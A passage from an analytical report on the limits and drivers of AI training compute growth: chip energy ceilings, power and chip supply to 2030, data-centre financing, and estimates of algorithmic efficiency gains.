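At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the ceiling around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 for the wider range. If efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, the central estimate moves to 2043. The B200's efficiency suggests that the slower rate may be more accurate. Sharma puts it at about 4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, but this counts operations the chip skips because some of the numbers are zero. Without them, it is about 2 × 10^12, only 1.4 times the H100's efficiency after two years. That leaves room for about a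 145-fold improvement before the ceiling.

These dates assume that progress continues at a steady rate until it suddenly stops. It will more likely slow down as the easier improvements run out, so chips may take longer to reach the ceiling or never get there.

The energy ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Even if chips were free, a dollar could buy at most about 10^22 16-bit operations, roughly 2,000 times what it buys with an H100 running at full speed for five years. If operations per dollar grew 49% a year, they would reach that limit in about 19 years.

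Cotra's forecast goes further. She expected compute per dollar to rise by six orders of magnitude from her 2020 starting point, to about 10^23 FLOP per dollar, and level off by 2100. Conventional silicon could reach that only if the chips cost almost nothing and used only 4-bit arithmetic, or if electricity became much cheaper.

Her assumptions for the 2020s and 2030s were more modest. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she thought compute per dollar could rise about 144-fold in 20 years. Better transistors would give a factor of three and designs specialised for deep learning a factor of six. The remaining factor of eight would come from cheaper production. Slower technological progress would make chips cheaper for a while, because manufacturers would have longer to recover their development costs and customers could use each chip for longer.

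### Is chip progress nearly over?

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that the gains from better chips had already ended. He is a useful critic because he is known for getting neural networks to work with fewer bits per number. He has written that Nvidia built his findings into its Blackwell chips.

Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that designers have since only added features that can each be added once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit for moving blocks of data, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. Now that these have been added, he expects further changes to be trade-offs, such as saving memory but slowing computation. He thinks better design of racks and data centres can still help, but only until 2026 or 2027.

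His physical argument is that a processor has to bring information from far away to where it does the arithmetic, and a larger memory is slower to reach because more of it is further off. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than the efficiency of moving data. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

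Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level chip programs at the cloud computing company Together AI, replied that better software could get much more out of existing hardware. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and running models often uses less than 10%. Training in 4-bit arithmetic would add to the gains from better software. Fu also points out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what the newest ones could produce.

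The two men debated this in January 2026 on the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. They were partly addressing different questions, since Dettmers is talking about how much better chips will get, whereas most of Fu's evidence concerns how much more developers can do with the chips they have. The gains Fu describes are also limited. Going from 20% utilisation to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, about as much as four years of price-performance growth at 49% a year, and no large training run gets near 100%. Low utilisation when running models is partly due to slow memory, which is the problem Dettmers describes, so software can recover only some of the lost compute.

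Dettmers is right that number formats are nearly used up, and the slow growth of memory bandwidth supports his argument about distance. His claim that GPUs stopped improving in 2018 is harder to accept. Buyers got about twice as much performance per dollar from the Blackwell generation, which makes training runs more affordable whether or not designers can repeat the gain. His conclusion also requires that nobody will find another one-off feature, although designers found six in the period he describes.

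Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In the early 2000s, an industry roadmap predicted that current leaking through switched-off transistors would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, a differently shaped transistor that leaks orders of magnitude less, and Ho and colleagues consider leakage negligible for their ceiling. Their estimate contradicts Dettmers's view that digital computing is close to its physical limits, at least for energy, but it doesn't include a way to achieve the remaining factor of 200 or what that would cost.

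### Other kinds of hardware

The ceiling applies only to conventional digital chips. One reader of Dettmers's essay objected that he had ignored analogue devices, which might be orders of magnitude better. Ho and colleagues also leave out analogue devices, along with optical and reversible computing. All three could in principle exceed the ceiling, but they are at very different stages of development.

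Three-dimensional chips are the furthest along. Manufacturers already stack layers on a large scale, which shortens the wires between them. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies, and AMD sells processors with extra memory mounted on top. Stacking layers that do arithmetic is harder because heat from the lower layers has to escape through those above. DARPA, the US military's research agency, once suggested that combining memory and processors in one 3D system might make computing 1,000 times as energy-efficient by 2021, but no AI chip on sale has come close to that.

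Optical fibre is already the standard way to carry data between racks and between data centres. Using light for arithmetic is much less advanced. Lightmatter, an American company, has run small neural networks on an optical processor. But light is hard to store, so such machines still need electronic memory and have to convert signals between optical and electronic form. In the near term, light will probably help more by replacing copper links than by replacing transistors.

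Analogue chips store each of a network's parameters as an electrical conductance (the inverse of resistance). Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and joining the wires adds the currents up. The chip multiplies where the parameters are stored, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory. IBM researchers have used experimental chips of this type for speech recognition, with a model thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones. The results are imprecise, and training is especially difficult because it has to change the conductances repeatedly by tiny amounts.

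Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that aims to get below Landauer's limit. A circuit that keeps enough information to run its calculation backwards doesn't have to erase bits, and by charging and discharging its wires gradually it can recover most of the energy instead of losing it as heat. But such circuits run more slowly and require a complete redesign. Researchers have built small test circuits that work this way, but nobody has built a reversible processor that can compete with a GPU.

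## How much more can money, factories and electricity provide?

Training compute has grown fivefold each year. A dollar buys about 49% more computing each year, but most of the growth has come from buying more chips and using more of them at once.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023 had 5.8 times the total computing power of those it sold in the same quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful. But customers spent 4.6 times as much in total, so each dollar bought only about 28% more computing power.

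The computing power that manufacturers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are hints that growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Computing power is growing about as fast as one would expect from the growth in spending. The large cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year, and the compute each dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together, these multiply total compute by about 2.5 a year.

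### What can keep growing

Leaving aside utilisation, the size of a training run depends on three things:

training compute = world's AI computing power × share used for the run × length of the run

The world's computing power can keep growing as long as people buy more chips. The share of it used for one training run can't go above 100%, and no developer wants a run to last for years, so growth from those two sources has to stop eventually.

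According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the largest training runs use about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while they last, so that share could grow at most 40-fold. The report projected that training runs would keep growing four- to fivefold a year while installed capacity grew only 2.3-fold. If a rising share made up the whole difference, it would have to double about once a year and would reach 100% in a little over five years.

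No company will get all the world's chips, though. Suppose one had 40% of them and put 80% of those into a single run, about the most Epoch AI thought plausible in 2024. The increase would then be 13-fold and would take less than four years at the same pace.

A developer could achieve some of that increase without obtaining more chips. OpenAI spent only about 6% of its 2024 compute budget on training GPT-4.5, so it could have done a much larger run by taking compute away from its experiments and customers.

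Training runs have also become longer, by about 20% a year since 2010. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for 72 days, and GPT-4 probably took about 100. Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed a year, because a developer who trains for that long can't use the better methods that researchers find in the meantime. Going from 100 days to 300 would triple training compute, but developers couldn't repeat that gain without exceeding a year.

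### When a few companies have most of the chips

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its newer chips also did more computation per watt, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's total AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation by the end of that year.

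Suppose two companies have 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. About seven months later they would have every AI chip in the world and could no longer outgrow everyone else. The total may now be growing more slowly. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of new chips do, the two companies would have 80% in about three years.

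They are getting some of this growth by taking over chips that others were using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal gave Anthropic a lot more compute but did not add to the world's supply.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both companies are increasing their spending much faster than the cloud companies that build most of the data centres.

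Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI expects them to reach that point within a few years. It doesn't expect progress to stop then, because manufacturers would still be adding and improving chips, and developers can train one model after another on the chips they have.

### Four limits on training runs by 2030

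In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would bring the largest training run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run |
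|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays between chips | About 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

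Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that developers would run short of power first and chips second.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times as much power as Meta used, or 6 gigawatts. The 8-bit arithmetic and longer run account for a factor of six, and developers can't repeat either saving many times.

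Six gigawatts is a small part of the 1,200 that American power plants can generate, but few places can deliver that much to one customer. The nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster, shared about 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI therefore also considered the country as a whole, and projected that data centres would have 90 gigawatts by 2030, about 30 of them for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI power and used 80% of its share for training, it could put about 8 gigawatts into one run.

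AI companies could get more electricity by paying for new power plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year from 2000 to 2010. Epoch AI calculated that even if AI companies paid for every plant themselves, the plants would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips, or 40% by 2030. The grid is harder to expand, because transmission lines take about ten years to build and new plants were waiting an average of five years for a connection.

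The bottlenecks in chip production were already high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, planned to more than double its packaging capacity in 2024 and then increase it by 60% a year through 2026. It had far more capacity for making the processors, and two million H100s would use only about 5% of its 5-nanometre capacity.

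If TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for AI chips, the supply could be about ten times as large. Apple set a partial precedent by taking around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023. But this increase too could happen only once, and it would leave phone and laptop makers without chips from those lines. Much of memory makers' growth in 2024 came the same way, from converting factories that had made ordinary memory.

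### Is there enough data?

More chips are of little use to a developer without new training data. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, while the public web had around 500 trillion, not counting duplicates. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (2.5 × 10^13) × (5 × 10^14), or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than half of what Epoch AI projected for 2030.

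Images and video could add training data. The internet has perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they come to over 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the text. The conversion is a guess, because nobody knows how much a model learns about language or reasoning from a second of video.

*AI in 2030* reports that training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would use up the web's text in about three and a half years. Epoch AI still expects developers to have enough data, mainly because models can generate it. Reasoning training already uses compute to generate data in place of human writing.

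Generating training data with existing models works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. For other subjects, Epoch AI suggested letting an existing model reason at length before it writes, which makes its output about as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating a whole training set this way would take roughly as much compute as the training itself. The developer would therefore need twice the compute, which means a delay of about five months if compute grows fivefold a year. But by 2024 nobody had shown that this worked for the initial training of a leading model, and models that learn too much from other models' output can get worse.

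### Waiting for the previous step

The last of the four limits is time. A model learns from its data in batches, one after another, because each batch corrects the parameters that the next one uses. Within a batch, the model's layers also have to run in order. Adding chips allows more computation per batch, but each batch still takes a minimum amount of time.

Suppose a model has 1,000 layers and each batch takes at least 120 microseconds per layer, about the minimum Epoch AI found for chips in a single server. Each batch then takes at least 0.12 seconds, so a nine-month training run can fit at most about 200 million batches. If each batch has 60 million tokens, rumoured to be the most OpenAI used for GPT-4, the model can train on 1.2 × 10^16 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would use about 4 × 10^31 FLOP.

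Chips in different servers take longer to exchange results than chips in the same server, which lowers the limit on the size of a training run. Still, Epoch AI's lowest estimate of that limit, 3 × 10^30 FLOP, is 15 times the size of the run it projected for 2030. Developers could raise the limit by using bigger batches, although beyond a certain size, a bigger batch improves the model little more than a smaller one.

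### How the projections look in late 2026

*AI in 2030* reached much the same conclusion as the 2024 study. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, which is 5 × 10^29 FLOP if measured from Grok 4. It estimated that the necessary data centres would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI now estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so the 6 gigawatts in the 2024 calculation would cost about $230 billion.

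Chip supply is well ahead of what the training run in the 2024 study would require. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most about a fifth of the supply, the world would need nearly 100 million by 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

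Power has also grown faster than expected. The 2024 study put the largest American AI company at about 10 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecasts reach that level in 2027. Other forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. These figures are partly based on plans, which could be delayed. But so far power hasn't stopped developers from installing chips much faster than Epoch AI thought they needed to. Memory is the more obvious shortage. It made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components in 2026, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

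Individual sites have also grown quickly. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), Epoch AI finds, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Computing power per unit of power capacity has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, as one would expect if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year.

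A site like Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow 40-fold from there in four years, or 2.5-fold a year. Sales of new chips are already growing at least that fast. If runs also became three times as long, computing power would only have to grow 1.9-fold a year. So the 2024 projection looks achievable even if the leading developers stop increasing their share of the world's chips. It is less clear whether anyone will want to spend that much on one model.

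### Training in several places at once

A developer that can't get 6 gigawatts in one place could spread the run over several data centres. Each site would keep a copy of the model and process its own part of every batch. The sites would combine their corrections to the parameters before starting the next batch. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in more than one data centre.

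The distance between data centres limits a training run less than it might seem to. If a loop of optical fibre 11,000 kilometres long connected data centres across the United States, a signal would take about 55 milliseconds to go round. Combining the corrections takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so the sites could do this about 240 million times in 300 days. Epoch AI calculates that, with 60 million tokens in each batch, this would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

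The amount of data the sites have to exchange is a bigger problem. A model with 16 trillion parameters has 16 terabytes of corrections at eight bits each, and every site has to send about twice that amount for each batch. One of the best network switches of 2024 could carry 51.2 terabits a second, so each exchange would take five seconds. A 300-day run would have time for only about 5 million batches, which limits it to 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

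The solution is to install more switches and fibre. Google has already connected data centres with many switches at each end, and Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second to be possible by 2030. Links that fast would allow training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP and would cost little compared with the chips. Training across several sites therefore looks like a realistic way around a local shortage of power, though it doesn't reduce the total number of chips or gigawatts a run needs.

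### Bigger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that construction times would soon slow the growth of developers' computing power. The more computing power a developer wants, the further back in the supply chain new construction has to start.

| What a developer needs | Investment | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
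| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI summarised this as one extra year for every tenfold increase in scale. The delays matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers didn't take the figure seriously. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide about the next one. As each step takes longer, they have to wait longer for that evidence.

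OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer construction times to delay this until around 2035, but acknowledged that the effect could be half as large. It noted that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could use a larger share of their chips for training.

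The slowdown hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's compute spending is now growing threefold a year, faster than when Epoch AI made the argument, and Anthropic's is growing fourfold. One reason is that these companies can still rent chips that others have already installed, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, which takes almost no time. They won't be able to do this once they are using most of the world's supply.

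Companies are also building data centres faster. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, even at around a gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana was due in late 2029 or 2030 when Epoch AI made its argument, but by June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

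Even so, the list of planned sites suggests some slowing. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the computing power of the largest site would rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents that July to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months instead of every seven. Somebody could still announce a larger site, but a site takes two years to build, which leaves little time to finish it before 2028. The list is also incomplete, because Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

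Chip factories are harder to speed up than data centres. A new one takes four or five years to build, so any that could add to supply in 2030 would need to be under way by now. Until then, manufacturers have to get more from existing factories by upgrading equipment and taking capacity from other products.

### Who pays for it?

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% with the AI boom.

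Five companies known as hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. They have paid for most of it with cash from their businesses, but this is becoming impossible because their capital spending is growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%, according to Epoch AI. Using data up to early 2026, Epoch AI projected that if both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of that year. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft wouldn't reach it until 2028.

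The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, although its operating cash flow rose by 30%. Wall Street's forecast of spending for 2026 still rose, from about $485 billion in January of that year to $730 billion by July.

All five hyperscalers are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. But to keep increasing their spending, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. FactSet (2026) describes a broader shift towards debt and leasing.

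Investors have been willing to lend so far. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in data centres and chips, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. About $35 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and five companies borrowed the other $15 billion to build the data centres. The lenders provided the money before the data centres existed and will be repaid from Anthropic's rent.

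Most of the lenders wanted protection in case Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and would be repaid last. Google gave similar guarantees for the data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

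That seems right for the next year or two, and it weakens the argument that investors will wait for the results of one step before paying for the next. But the guarantees come from companies that profit from selling the chips. If demand for AI fell short, they would lose sales while also having to cover other people's losses.

In the long run, customers have to pay for all of this. OpenAI was earning at a rate of over $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Few companies of any size have ever grown so quickly. Yet if spending on AI levelled off at $1 trillion a year, the owners of the chips would eventually have to earn at least that much each year to get their money back, which is nearly ten times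 what the two companies take in together. (Advertising and other uses of AI chips would cover part of it.)

If their combined revenue tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in about two years. If spending also kept growing 70% a year, revenue would take about four years to catch up. By then both would be around $8 trillion, or about 7% of what the world produces today. AI would have to do a considerable part of the world's work for customers to pay that much.

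Keeping up the leading developers' fourfold annual growth would be much harder. Once they can no longer grow by taking over other people's chips, world spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving 49% a year. Stewart reports a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. From there, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had already started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

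## How far can better algorithms reduce the hardware needed?

Better algorithms let developers match an older model's performance with less training computation, while more money and better chips increase the computation they can supply.

An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less training compute to reach the same performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Cotra's compute requirements assume 2020 algorithms. They stay the same in effective compute, but the physical FLOP needed to meet them falls each year as algorithms improve.

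The rate of algorithmic improvement greatly affects how much compute is needed. The table starts from a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a few times Cotra's medium-horizon figure, and shows how much would still be required after six years of improvement at different rates. The last column compares that with the 5 × 10^27 FLOP that a site like Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Gain after six years | Physical compute still needed | Number of 100-day runs on Colossus 2 |
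|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 4.8-fold | 2 × 10^34 FLOP | 4 million |
| 3-fold | 729-fold | 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP | 27,000 |
| 6-fold | 47,000-fold | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 430 |
| 10-fold | 1 million-fold | 10^29 FLOP | 20 |

Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, hardware investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion.

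On these figures, better algorithms account for nearly half of the growth, counted in orders of magnitude. Progress in algorithms is much harder to measure than chip prices. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate, sixfold a year for modern models, which would double the combined growth to 22.5-fold a year.

### How researchers measure the gain

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old result and see how much less compute newer methods need to reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best-known image recognition network of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency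 grew about 1.7-fold a year.

This was Cotra's main evidence, but she deliberately assumed slower progress for a transformative model. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she reasons that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition. They can't do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one and so they can't check whether a new method reduces the compute it needs. Such a model might also need separate improvements in vision, language and movement. These were sensible reasons for caution, but algorithms for language models turned out to be improving faster than those for image recognition.

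Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. They studied hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023, fitting a statistical formula to published figures on model size, training data and performance rather than retraining the models.

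The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, but some have better algorithms and data than others. If those developers also have more compute, the formula can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

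Another difficulty is that tests wear out. Once models score close to 100%, a test can't show any further progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They estimated how capable each model was and how difficult each test was from the scores, then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

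Here k is how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes from the same family, trained with the same recipe. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

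The estimated gain from better algorithms depends heavily on k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. A lower k means extra compute helps less, so better algorithms must explain more of the progress. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

The top of that range is hard to reconcile with a requirement as high as 10^35 FLOP. Six years of 50-fold annual gains would have reduced that requirement to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Either progress has been slower than that, or much of it doesn't apply to a transformative model, or the requirement was originally even higher.

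Comparisons between individual models give lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

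Several published figures are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold for open models. The open-model estimate doesn't necessarily support the others, because it is based on the falling price of running models, which can drop without training needing less compute.

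Anson Ho, who led both statistical studies, now guesses that the true rate of algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year across all stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows initial training on text. His 80% interval is from twofold to 50-fold, and he says he might give a different answer on another day.

### Catching up is easier than going first

The highest estimates measure the yearly drop in the training compute needed to match what another developer has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average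 weighted by the author's choice of weights.

Each line rests on only a few models, so the timing of a single release can have a huge effect on its slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that treating this as a trend would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or 244 million-fold in a year.

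Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. Some newer models also match older ones partly by reasoning for longer, which takes extra compute that isn't counted in training compute.

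| Estimate | What it measures | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching a 2012 result in image recognition | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models of 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, combining many tests | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
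| MIRI | Matching an earlier model at the lowest cost | 16- to 60-fold | 2- to 200-fold (forecast for the next year) |

Developers can't distil the first transformative model from an earlier one, because none will exist. So it would be a mistake to reduce Cotra's requirement by the catch-up rate of 60-fold a year. That rate is more useful for estimating how soon after the first model developers with much less hardware could build their own.

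But measuring progress on old results can also make it look too slow. Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency may often improve fastest before anyone has achieved a result at all. Reaching the best performance of 2019 with the methods of 2012 might have taken an astronomical amount of compute, and the 44-fold gain doesn't include that progress. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements. Rates based on the leading models, such as the sixfold estimate, are therefore probably the best guide to how much compute a new achievement will need, although they still cover only tasks that somebody has managed to do.

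### Gains that appear only at large scale

If algorithms had become ten times as efficient every year, they would have improved nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out in late 2024. Such a large gain looks suspicious because the two models have fairly similar designs.

Better training data may explain some of the gain. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web text, and now they select their data carefully and add text that other models have written for particular tasks. They also buy data from companies such as Surge AI, which had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. But if much of the gain comes from data aimed at known tasks, it may not carry over to work for which nobody has collected good data, such as running a research programme.

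The other explanation is that some methods help more as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a new algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. A developer who tested it only on a small model would miss most of its value.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested for such effects by training small language models with and without various innovations of the previous decade. Together, these innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a factor of 100, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

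They then compared LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. The LSTM was the standard network design for language before 2017, and nearly all language models today use the Transformer. The Transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach the highest level they compared. Extending both trends to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all innovations, or about 2.1 times a year.

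Two changes accounted for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters against data contributed a factor of 3.7. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6.

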